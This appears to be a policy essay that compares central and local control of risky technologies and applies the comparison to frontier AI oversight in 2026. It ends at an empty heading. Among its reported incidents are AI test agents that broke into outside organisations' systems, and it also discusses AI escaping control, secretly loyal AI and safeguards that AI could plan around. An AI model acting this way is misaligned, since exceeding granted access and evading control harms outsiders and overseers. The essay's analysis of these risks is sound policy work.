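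In *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously let the moratorium stand. A state may therefore refuse a plant because it would be uneconomic, but not because the state considers it unsafe. The legal commentary *Pacific Gas and Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources* concluded that the ruling made further state involvement possible but might interfere with a substantial federal interest. State AI laws now raise similar questions of pre-emption.

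Dividing authority by subject avoids fifty separate safety regimes, but it exposes every state that accepts a reactor to the same federal error. It also limits each state to accepting or refusing a reactor. Suppose a reactor would bring a state 10 in cheap power but cause expected accident losses of 12. A second containment wall would cost 3 and cut those losses to 4. The state would gain 3 from a reactor with the wall, but it may not demand one for safety reasons. Its best remaining choice is to refuse the reactor and give an economic reason.

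The European Union divides authority over genetically modified (GM) crops in a similar way. Each crop needs EU authorisation after the European Food Safety Authority has assessed its risks, according to *Directive (EU) 2015/412*, a presentation by European Commission official Brégeon. A member state could already restrict an authorised crop provisionally if new information appeared. Since the European Parliament and Council adopted *Directive (EU) 2015/412* in 2015, a state can also ban cultivation in all or part of its territory for other reasons.

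Under a 2015 change to EU rules, a member state can ask for its territory to be left out of an authorisation to grow a GM crop, or pass its own ban afterwards. *Genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015), a European Parliament summary, specifies that the reasons for a ban must differ from those covered by the EU's environmental risk assessment. The Council of the EU (2015) presented the change as a way to respect the preferences of citizens and farmers. By October 2015, 19 of the 28 member states had asked to keep GM crops out of all or part of their territory.

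The opt-out suits a dispute over what kind of farming people want, which a risk assessment cannot settle. It may also reduce aggregate risk by accident. If the central assessors wrongly approved a harmful crop, a ban on planting would protect farmland in the states that had opted out, though much less if pollen or seeds crossed the border.

Both arrangements depend on the reason an authority gives, which may not be its real one. A lack of storage for nuclear waste is both a cost and a hazard. People who fear a technology can therefore present a safety objection as an objection to cost, and a court may have trouble telling which it is.

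### A federal limit behind the veil

Some people object to others using a technology anywhere, whatever experts say about its safety. *Moral Federalism* (Janeba, 2004) models such disputes, such as those over assisted suicide and stem cell research. Policy ranges from 0 (a complete ban) to 1 (no restriction). Opponents lose something for every person who uses the technology, wherever that person lives. Would-be users lose when a rule restricts them or other users. Under special assumptions, the model also describes pollution that harms everyone equally wherever it starts.

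Under central control, a national majority chooses one policy. Under local control, people sort themselves into two regions, one that bans the technology and one that permits it. Janeba's federal system adds a national limit on how permissive a region may be. The limit is a weighted average of what the national majority wants and what the two regions want, like a compromise between two chambers of a parliament.

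Suppose opponents are in the majority. Behind a veil of ignorance, adding the federal limit to local control lowers the expected loss if and only if full central control would also lower it. If everyone who wants the technology permitted would also use it, the condition is

*C* × *c* > *a* + (*L* − 1) × *f*

where each of *C* opponents loses *c* for every user. Under a ban, each of *L* would-be users loses *a* on her own account and *f* for each of the other users.

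In an example with 55 opponents and 45 would-be users, where *c* is 1, *f* is 0.5 and *a* is 20, an opponent loses 45 under local control and a would-be user loses 42 under a central ban. The federal limit is 0.25 if the regions have half of the weight in setting it. The table compares the three systems, then repeats the comparison with *a* at 40, which raises each would-be user's loss under a ban to 62. Its last two rows use squared losses, which give extra weight to large losses.

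| | Local control | Federal limit | Central control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, ban costs each user 42 | 24.8 | 20.4 | 18.9 |
| Average loss, ban costs each user 62 | 24.8 | 27.1 | 27.9 |
| Average squared loss, ban costs each user 42 | 1,114 | 516 | 794 |
| Average squared loss, ban costs each user 62 | 1,114 | 1,043 | 1,730 |

Janeba's chooser minimises the average loss. Losses in the model rise in a straight line as policy changes, so the average loss under the federal limit always falls between those of the two pure systems, and the limit is never the best of the three. A risk-averse chooser might instead minimise the average squared loss. The federal limit then does best in both cases, even where local control beats central control and the limit fails Janeba's condition. Risk aversion is therefore a reason to compromise between levels when a half-measure exists, but it is less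 helpful in deciding who should control a yes-or-no licence.

People who know which side they are on may want a federal limit even when it raises the average loss. In the example, the limit cuts each opponent's loss from 45 to about 11, regardless of how much the users lose. Janeba finds that each opponent gains most when opponents have only a bare majority, because the limit then restrains more users.

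The result also holds with a moderate group added, as long as the federal limit is no stricter than the policy moderates want. If it is stricter, they have to weigh the restriction on themselves against the restraint on others, and the model gives no clear answer.

### Do local authorities try more new things?

US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis argued in 1932 that a state can serve as a laboratory, trying a new policy without putting the rest of the country at risk. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, object that a central government can also try a policy in a few places. They cite a 2003 survey that found well over 100 such pilot schemes in Britain over five years.

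The model has three regions and two periods. Suppose a trial succeeds 40% of the time. A success brings a gain of 1 in each period, while a failure brings a single loss of 2, after which the region returns to its old policy. A region that runs the trial alone can expect 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4, so no local government will run it. But if the other two regions could copy a success in full, each would gain 0.4 on average, and the trial would be worth 0.4 to the country as a whole. Local control leads to too few trials because each government ignores what its neighbours could learn.

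A candidate for national office needs to win only two of the three regions, so she can offer them the benefits of a trial in the third. In the example, candidates propose one trial on average. They would do so even if a success were worth only 0.2 elsewhere, although the country would then lose 0.24 on average from the trial. Central control can therefore lead to too many trials. It can also lead to too few, because candidates ignore how much the region outside their coalition could learn. In Cai and Treisman's basic model, central control still produces at least as many trials as local control, but there are exceptions in some extensions.

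Risk aversion strengthens the case for local control here. If voters disliked the risk so much that failure counted as a loss of 4 instead of 2, the trial would leave the country worse off by 0.8 on average, even if every region could copy a success. National candidates would still propose a trial, while local governments would not. Local control is better in this case because it restrains experiments, which is the reverse of Brandeis's argument.

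That restraint disappears when a trial harms people in other regions. Local governments ignore this harm, so they may run more trials than a national government would, leaving the country worse off. Trials of a technology with a weakest-link risk are an extreme case, because one region gains the knowledge while all regions share the danger.

Cai and Treisman's historical evidence is suggestive at best. Of the 30 countries then in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the United States was the 23rd to pass national laws on old-age pensions, disability or survivors' benefits. Many things other than federalism could explain that delay.

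The two levels could also divide the work of experimenting. Local governments could run the trials while a central body paid for them, published the results and made sure that regions tried different things. Cai and Treisman cite John Stuart Mill's view that power may be local but knowledge is most useful when centralised.

### Who answers for a mistake?

Polycentric governance gives several partly independent authorities overlapping powers. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, some for centuries, without state regulation or private ownership. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* recounts that where these arrangements lasted, the people who used a resource also governed it and bore the consequences. If one way of catching rule-breakers failed, another could still work. In eastern Spain, irrigators'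 associations divide the water within each canal, and a tribunal in Valencia settles disputes between communities.

The same essay argues that local authority fails when these supports are missing. If nobody has decided who belongs to the community, an organised minority can speak for everyone else. Small communities may also lack the money and legal power to set common standards, and someone has to settle their disagreements. The essay is an opinion piece and does not measure how often such failures occur. It argues for an alternative resembling the Spanish system, with local bodies doing most of the governing and a higher level handling what they cannot.

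The users Ostrom studied wanted their fish and water to last, which makes her cases a favourable sample. A reader commenting on the essay points out that workers may call a new technology unsafe because it threatens their jobs. Owners of a technology can have the opposite bias.

Overlapping authorities may also become careless if each relies on the other. Suppose one inspector, knowing that she alone is responsible, catches 90% of dangerous reactor designs. Two equally careful inspectors who err independently would catch 99%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 65%, together they would catch about 88%, fewer than the one careful inspector. A double veto therefore needs clear rules about who must check what, and who is responsible for a dangerous design that both inspectors approve.

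People can also hold an authority to account by leaving it. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested this in five matched pairs of simulations. Each simulation used 30 language-model agents, all copies of GPT-6 Luna. In one simulation of each pair, all the agents began in a single group under a randomly chosen leader. In the other, they began independently and could volunteer to lead or choose to join a group.

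Every run lasted 20 periods of five rounds. Exploited followers had to leave at the end of the period, though they might later get a chance to rejoin. The fixed cost was 1 per round, the loss of control 0.6 and the possible theft 0.4. With these values, a group in the model is worth joining and has an honest leader only if it has three to seven members.

| | Began with one leader | Began independently |
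|---|---|---|
| Periods with at least two groups of three to seven agents | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Rate of exploitation of followers after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Leaders' share of the net gains from forming groups | 104.4% | 91.9% |

If the leaders' share of the gains is above 100%, followers as a whole did worse than if they had stayed independent. Starting with dispersed authority reduced exploitation, but leaders still kept most of the gains. Some groups grew to 14 members before breaking up.

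Departure was certain, yet it often failed to deter leaders because they could find new followers. The formula for the largest honest group assumes that a leader cannot replace the followers she loses. Given 1,988 of the decisions that Luna had faced as leader, GPT-6 Sol began new exploitation in 41.8% of them, compared with 31.8% for Luna. Where only Sol did so, it mostly mentioned replacement members in its written explanations, while Luna mostly mentioned the higher costs that would follow a departure.

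These rates are no guide to how often human leaders abuse their power. The researchers instructed every agent to maximise its own payoff, and the simulated world had no courts, press or elections. An agent's decisions could not harm anyone outside its group. Agents could not see whether a leader had exploited others, so a bad reputation could not spread. All 30 agents were copies of one model and may have shared habits. With only five pairs of runs, the differences between the two starting points could be partly due to chance.

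## Which model fits frontier AI and the bodies that oversee it?

Frontier AI already has several overlapping overseers, though nobody designed them as a system. Companies set safety rules for their own models, US states and the European Union have passed laws, and the United States and China have begun to discuss the dangers. Whether to centralise more of this authority depends on facts about AI that the formal models take as given, such as how far the harm from one mistake would spread.

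### Who oversees frontier AI in December 2026?

AI companies make most of the decisions about training and releasing their own models. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes the written policies that guide these decisions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define levels of dangerous capability and require stronger safeguards at higher levels. Each policy binds only the company that wrote it. Anthropic says it can lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without those safeguards. This is similar to the earlier example in which regions dropped their bans once a neighbour had exposed everyone anyway.

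On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. Each company promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and have a committee of its board review the results. The accord is voluntary, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), although its text allows that laws may follow. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies have agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027.

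Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so states have passed their own. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027.

The Trump administration has tried to displace state laws without a federal statute. A December 2025 executive order told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge those laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC argues that a president has no power to override state law this way. In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a broader task force that takes over the earlier one's work, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence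 Task Force*.

A federal law may still settle the matter. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As introduced in July, it would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and one of the bill's two sponsors is rewriting it to displace only weaker state laws, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The bill would then set a central minimum that states could exceed.

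The White House can also influence states without pre-empting them. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

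The European Union has stronger central powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit checks will not apply until December 2027 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

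So far, countries have only talked to each other about overseeing AI. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents to each other (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that when Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On the same visit, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The United Nations' scientific panel on AI can publish warnings but cannot give orders.

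*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) concludes that outsiders can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything at most AI companies. The European Commission is a partial exception because it can keep a model off the EU market, but it has no authority over a company that trains and uses the model elsewhere. In the terms of the formal models, control over frontier AI is therefore still mostly local, with firms as the local authorities.

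### How well can experts judge the risk?

In Arcuri and Dari-Mattiacci's model, if the risk is independent and people are risk-averse, central control is better when experts are good and local control is better when they are poor. Experts on frontier AI may be closer to poor than good. Mengesha cites Lukošiūtė and Swanda's finding that even sophisticated tests of an AI model's capabilities fail to capture how risks develop in the real world.

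Experts also disagree about the size of the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests safety methods, puts the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar put the chance of doom from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, below 10%. In the veil-of-ignorance example, a mildly risk-averse person switched to central control once the chance of catastrophe under local control passed 8.4%. This disagreement could therefore leave the choice between central and local control unsettled.

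Arcuri and Dari-Mattiacci expected decisions to move to the centre as experts learned more about a technology. That may not happen with AI, because the technology changes while experts study it. The UN panel has warned that today's safeguards may fail once AI systems can understand and plan around them. But outside experts may soon see more, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised independent evaluators the same permanent access as employees.

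A central body also needs its own experts. The committee in the model includes every expert in the country, but *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU unit that evaluates frontier AI models had 36 staff when its new powers began. Many of the people who know most about these AI models work for the companies that build them. If a regulator has 35 experts who are each right 55% of the time, their majority is right about 72% of the time if they err independently, but only about 64% if they all rely on the same test in half of their decisions.

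Such shared errors seem likely because the leading companies' policies all combine capability tests, monitoring after release and attempts by staff to make the model misbehave. So a danger one company misses may escape the others too. Competition partly counters this by giving companies a reason to look for faults in their rivals' systems. As in the earlier examples, shared errors weaken the case for local control of independent risks but make local control of weakest-link risks less dangerous.

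### How far can one developer's mistake spread?

In 2026, mistakes by AI developers harmed organisations that had no say in how the developers ran their tests. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own test records and found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations, as Rosenbacke and colleagues report.

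These incidents were spillovers but not weakest-link failures, because the harm reached only a few organisations, and people were able to stop it. The UN panel cautioned that this does not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable systems. The incidents show that harm can spread from a developer to outsiders, but we cannot use them to estimate how likely a future mistake is to harm everyone.

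That probability matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. Six developers, three in each of two countries, have each built a dangerous model. Each developer wrongly decides to release its model 5% of the time, and each release has a probability *s* of harming everyone. A national or world authority would make one decision for all the developers under it, and would also be wrong 5% of the time. The table gives the chance that everyone is harmed if all errors are independent.

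| Who decides | *s* = 10% | *s* = 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the six developers | 3.0% | 26.5% |
| Two national authorities | 2.7% | 9.8% |
| One world authority | 2.3% | 5.0% |

When *s* is 10%, it hardly matters who decides. When it is 100%, moving decisions from companies to national governments removes most of the danger, and a world authority halves what remains. But if the six developers always erred together, the figure in the last column would be 5% whoever decided. Central control also loses its benefit if the central authorities make mistakes too often. With *s* at 100%, two national authorities that were each wrong more than about 14% of the time would be worse than six developers each wrong 5% of the time.

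For many uses of AI, *s* is practically zero. A faulty hiring tool in one state can treat thousands of applicants unfairly, but it does not endanger people in states that ban it. For the most capable models, *s* could be high because anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can copy them and use the model without the developer's safeguards.

Few developers can train such models from scratch, though. The 10²⁶ threshold in the FRONTIER Act and the Utah bill is based on the assumption that a regulator can identify dangerous models by the computing power used to train them. As long as that is true, a national authority has only a handful of companies to watch. Watching them becomes much less useful if anyone can do the same harm with a stolen or published model.

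### Can people undo the harm?

A company that runs a model only on its own servers can switch it off, and a regulator can order the company to do so. Nobody can recall copies that have spread. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people control an irreversible decision only if they can stop it before the consequences take hold. Reviewing a model after its release is therefore enough for an ordinary product, but too late for a model that could escape or give its users a dangerous new weapon.

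There may also be less time to stop a decision. Companies increasingly use AI to build AI, and Rosenbacke and colleagues worry that they will do so faster than anyone can check the results. Financial commitments also make it harder to slow down. Anthropic alone signed agreements for computing power worth up to an estimated $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and many of them run for years. The company could still slow down, but it would have to pay for computing power it was not using.

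Institutions can be hard to undo as well. In the reactor example, a bad national regulator could do a lot of harm, but voters could eventually replace its leaders. A government with sole control of the most powerful AI might prevent voters from replacing its leaders. A mistaken release of AI and a mistaken choice of who controls it could both be permanent, so irreversibility is a weaker argument for central control here than it was for gene drives.

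### Who gains and who loses?

Some of AI's effects already look polarised. Rugaber and colleagues report that spending on data centres has lifted the stock market and enriched higher-income Americans, while people living near planned data centres have organised against them. A town can refuse a data centre, and in the worked example higher stakes made local control more attractive because of this ability to refuse. But a worker whose job is at risk gains little from a local ban if her employer's competitors can use AI in the next state.

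Countries also have unequal stakes. In a paper on international AI governance, Cihon and colleagues point out that states find it hard to agree on central rules for a new technology when a few have much more at stake than the rest. The United States and China, which lead in AI, have the most to give up.

A catastrophe that killed everyone would not be polarised, because everyone would lose, but the costs of preventing one would still fall unevenly. Mengesha describes safety as a public good whose benefits reach nearly everyone, while the costs fall on the companies that must slow down or limit their products. Even a company that would be better off if all of them were careful has a reason to wait for the others to act first.

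He also cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avert a shared disaster. When people did not know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even though they understood the danger and preferred to cooperate. Nobody knows how much caution is enough for frontier AI, so voluntary promises may fail for the same reason.

The size of these gains and losses is uncertain, and much of the evidence comes from interested parties. The CCIA, a technology trade group, estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on the group's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

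### How likely is a central authority to be captured or abused?

The calculations so far assume that a central authority makes honest mistakes. It may instead serve the companies it regulates, which economists call regulatory capture, or use its power to stay in office. Cihon and colleagues argue that centralisation makes capture easier by giving lobbyists a single target. They cite undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. But having many separate bodies does not guarantee independence, because rich companies and states can afford to send representatives to every one of them.

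The American government has a say in who can build a frontier model because it controls exports of the advanced chips that developers need in huge numbers to train one. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's head, the Trump administration agreed to let the chipmaker sell one of its powerful chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD to Chinese buyers, though none had yet been shipped.

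Lobbying does not prove capture, since the administration may have had other reasons for its decision. There was also pushback within the government, as members of both parties in Congress called for tighter controls and the Commerce Department acted in November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Still, one department's decision changed the rules for every buyer in China. A government could use the same power to withhold chips from a company it disliked for reasons unrelated to safety.

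Local authorities can also serve the wrong people. A company that regulates itself can put its owners first without any lobbying. States have a mixed record of resisting pressure. Utah dropped its bill under pressure from the White House, while Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 despite the CCIA's request for a veto. By the CCIA's count, states considered 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. A company that wants weak rules everywhere has to win in many states, but it may need to win in only one if that state's mistake can harm everyone.

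### One international body or many?

Cihon and colleagues compare central and fragmented governance using the history of other international institutions. Their first criterion is political power. The World Trade Organization became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures that might conflict with its rules. Environmental governance has no central authority, and its policies have sometimes conflicted with each other. For years, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged substitute chemicals that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases.

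A central body also saves money and makes it easier to take part. Poor countries and charities cannot send people to dozens of separate meetings, and several AI bodies would compete for the same few specialists. A national committee had a similar advantage in Arcuri and Dari-Mattiacci's model.

International agreements can take years to reach, which counts against centralisation. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26%. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cutting them by 38%. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. AI developers release new models several times in that time, so a treaty could be out of date before it took effect.

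A central body can also be brittle once it exists, unable to adapt when circumstances change. A fragmented system fails completely only if all its parts fail at once. This is the diversification argument again, and it has the same limit when a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe.

Strict rules also drive countries away, so the rules that everyone accepts tend to be weak. The United States could join the Paris Agreement on climate change only because negotiators made most of its promises non-binding. Cihon and colleagues mention the possibility of splitting military AI into smaller agreements, which powerful states might accept one at a time. The understanding between Trump and Xi on military decisions looks like a small step in this direction, but neither government has said how it would check that the other complies.

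Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be useful, but that getting stuck with a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They survey precedents, which isn't enough to establish how likely each outcome is. Few of their examples involve a danger that one country's mistake could spread worldwide within weeks. For such a danger, the slowness of treaties is a reason to start negotiating early or to begin with the few countries that matter most. Trump's opposition to global rules makes a strict worldwide body unlikely for now.

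### One regulator or one developer?

People often use "centralising AI" to mean either a central regulator, which sets rules for everyone who builds AI, or a central developer, which is the only one allowed to build it. The two carry different risks.

Some people have proposed centralizing work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. They would merge Western companies' AGI work into one project closely tied to the US government. Davidson and Hadshar compare one such project with several in three respects.

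Companies racing each other may neglect safety for fear of losing, and a merger would remove that pressure between Western companies. Regulation could also reduce that pressure, and competition sometimes improves safety, for instance when companies publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. A merger's effect on the race with China is unclear. The United States could gain a larger lead by pooling its computing power, which would give it more time to be careful. But China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal American models.

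Security is also hard to predict. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but it would also be a more attractive target. The government could instead require strong security from several companies, or provide it to them.

Davidson and Hadshar are less uncertain about the concentration of power. A single project would have no Western rival with the knowledge and the motive to expose its abuses. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems to the public and would work more closely with the government. They fear that a small group could use such a project to seize power permanently, perhaps by building AI that is secretly loyal to the group. Laws could impose checks on the project, but the project might ignore them once it was powerful enough.

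Their best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, though they stress that they could easily be wrong. The answer would change if several companies could not keep their models secure, if good regulation of several companies proved impossible, or if the danger from misaligned AI were much larger than they think.

In the example with six developers, merging each country's three developers into one reduces the danger only as much as putting them under a national authority does. A fiercer race between the two countries could also make the merged projects more careless. Regulation would leave rivals in place to expose each other's failures. Most arguments for central control over weakest-link risks are therefore arguments for central regulation, and they support a single developer only if regulation cannot control those risks.

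### Does AI weaken the case for local knowledge?

One of the oldest arguments for local control is that local people know things a central authority cannot. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much of the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among individuals, who often cannot put it into words. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI could change this by turning local knowledge into data that people can copy and send, and by processing far more of that data than any human planner can.

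Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the head office and branch managers of a chain of cafés. Each of them chooses how much effort to put into the business, and owning the assets gives a person more reason to make an effort. Two numbers determine who should own them:

- *λ* is how many times more productive a manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs all the assets together.
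- *α* is the share of a manager's productivity with headquarters that she could achieve without it, using her own branch.

If knowledge can move freely, central ownership is certain to do better when

*λ* > 1 + 3*α*

For instance, if a manager could achieve 20% of her productivity alone, central ownership is better whenever coordination makes her effort more than 1.6 times as productive. But if she cannot pass on her knowledge, local ownership is better. If head office owns the ovens, it gains nothing from coordinating them without knowing what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and the manager has less reason to find out. AI makes such knowledge transferable, which moves the business from the second case towards the first.

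This weakens the argument that only a local regulator can know how a technology affects local people. For example, a national authority with good data might know how much of a contaminated food people eat in each region. But the model concerns owners who all want the business to do well. It does not include a regulator who serves an industry or a leader who wants to stay in power, and better information would help both pursue those aims. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power.

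If AI can give a national regulator the knowledge of every town, it can also give every town the knowledge of a national committee, which would remove one of the main advantages of central control. But if the towns all relied on the same AI system, their errors would be less independent. The information regulators lack most may be about the models themselves. Companies already have this information on their computers and can easily copy it, so regulators' access depends on whether the companies are willing to share it.

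### Would concentrated control be safer?

Some people defend a much stronger form of centralisation, in which one person or a small group controls superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. They begin with the weakest-link problem. If many people each had an AI that could invent new weapons or build a better AI, one malicious owner could harm everyone. Preventing that would require monitoring all the owners, and whoever monitored them would hold concentrated power anyway.

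They also expect absolute power to corrupt less than history suggests. They think past rulers did most of their harm out of greed, ignorance or fear of rivals. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and could be generous while giving up almost nothing. Most people care about others at least a little, so most such rulers would treat people well and might become better over time.

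The weakest-link part of this argument is strong if AI gives each owner that much power and defence cannot keep up with attack. The psychological part is much harder to accept. Nobody has ever held secure and absolute power, so we cannot tell from history how people would behave with it. The people who end up in control will have won a competition for it, so they may be unusually ruthless. Some harm could also come from sincere but mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that certain beings cannot suffer.

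People behind a veil of ignorance would also have to consider what happens if the prediction is wrong. Suppose 95% of possible rulers would govern well and 5% would govern terribly. A country can ordinarily hope to recover once a bad ruler is gone, but if nobody could ever remove the ruler, a strongly risk-averse person might reject the gamble however good the other 95% were. She would accept it only if she thought sharing control was even more likely to end in disaster.

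An authority might instead forbid others to build certain dangerous systems and have none itself. This would reduce the risk of abuse, but some risk would remain because a body strong enough to enforce the ban everywhere would be hard to keep in check.

### Which parts of AI are independent risks, and which are weakest-link risks?

No single model fits all of AI, because its risks spread in different ways. The table matches some of these risks to their closest models.

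| Part of AI | Closest model | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit and school tools | Independent risk | Companies may refuse to adapt their products to many different rules |
| Fraud and deepfakes | Independent risk with some spillover | More of the harm crosses borders |
| AI agents that break into outside systems | Between independent and weakest-link | More capable agents do wider or lasting damage |
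| Theft or release of a model that could help cause a mass disaster | Weakest-link risk | Defences improve faster than attacks |
| AI that escapes human control | Weakest-link risk | People can reliably contain or shut down such systems |
| Safety methods that any developer can copy | Best-shot | Companies keep them secret |

For the first two rows, the models give local authorities a large role. People differ in how they want schools or employers to use AI, and a bad rule in one state does limited harm elsewhere. But local control may spread the risk less than it appears to. If fifty states separately approve the same company's hiring tool, one hidden flaw will affect them all.

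Where some harm crosses borders, a central minimum standard may work better than leaving everything to local authorities. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, and both national authorities and the EU's central AI Office enforce the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Images made in one country can reach another, but victims may want help from an authority nearby.

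For the weakest-link rows, the models support central regulation, and the case for it grows stronger as AI models become easier to copy and mistakes harder to reverse. Doug Fiefia, the Republican state lawmaker behind the Utah bill, would divide responsibility in a similar way, leaving fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states and catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, as Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

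Federal rules could leave stricter state rules in place. For a weakest-link risk, replacing strong state rules with weak federal ones could leave everyone less safe. A strict state rule protects the rest of the country only if it changes what a developer does everywhere. California is well placed to achieve this because several leading developers are headquartered there.

A federal authority would still be local on a world scale. It could prevent dangerous releases by American companies but not by Chinese ones. The dialogue between the two countries therefore matters more for weakest-link risks than its modest results so far suggest, because an agreement would cover many of the most important developers.

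The case in the last row of the table requires a different arrangement. If one developer finds a reliable way to control AI, it could protect everyone, so it helps to have many teams trying different methods. A central regulator could support them by requiring companies to share what they learn about safety, while still forbidding them to release any model that fails its tests.

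## Which level of AI oversight would each group choose?

The models imply that AI risks that can spread to everyone should be regulated centrally, with a large local role for most other risks. Whether anyone adopts this division depends on what voters, companies and officials want. Researchers have surveyed the public about this, and companies and governments have published positions that may be partly tactical.

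### What people in seven countries prefer

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Support for regulating AI averaged 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, ranging from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China.

To learn what kind of regulation people wanted, the researchers used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between randomly combined packages of features. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. A proposal aimed to strengthen either innovation or people's safety. Either government authorities or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally.

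People's choices depended most on whether a proposal aimed at safety or innovation, and they chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often. They chose government rules about 3 points more often than company rules, and international rules more often than national ones by about the same margin. The preferences are somewhat stronger than these gaps suggest, because the two proposals in a pair were the same on each feature about 43% of the time. When the proposals differed on a feature, people chose safety over innovation about 61% of the time and international over national rules about 53% of the time.

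The small average lead for international rules combines quite different results from the seven countries.

| Country | Who should write the rules? | At which level? |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Companies, by a small margin | International |
| China | Government | National |
| Germany | Government | International |
| India | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | No clear preference | International |
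| United Kingdom | Government | International |
| United States | Government | No clear preference |

People in the United States and China may feel they would give up more by accepting international rules, while people elsewhere might gain some say over companies their own governments cannot control. The preference for international rules was strongest for military AI, where one country's choices clearly affect others. Both patterns fit the models, in which stakes and spillovers determine who wants central control.

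Another result fits the theory less well. If AI is a weakest-link risk, people who see it as dangerous should want more central control. In the survey, people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or expected it to harm them personally, did put more weight on safety. But perceived risk made much less difference to whether they preferred national or international rules, and international rules did not appeal more when a proposal aimed at safety. People had a stronger preference for international rules if they generally wanted their country to cooperate on global problems, even if it lost some sovereignty. Left-wing and right-wing respondents did not differ in this preference.

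A lead of 3 points is also small enough to depend on how researchers ask the question. The preference for international rules was 2.8 points stronger on the topic people saw last than on the one they saw first, a difference about as large as the average lead. The proposals did not mention loss of sovereignty, so support might fall if people pictured foreign inspectors in their own country's data centres. The preference for safety is much larger and did not depend on the order of topics.

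### Whom Americans would trust to run advanced AI

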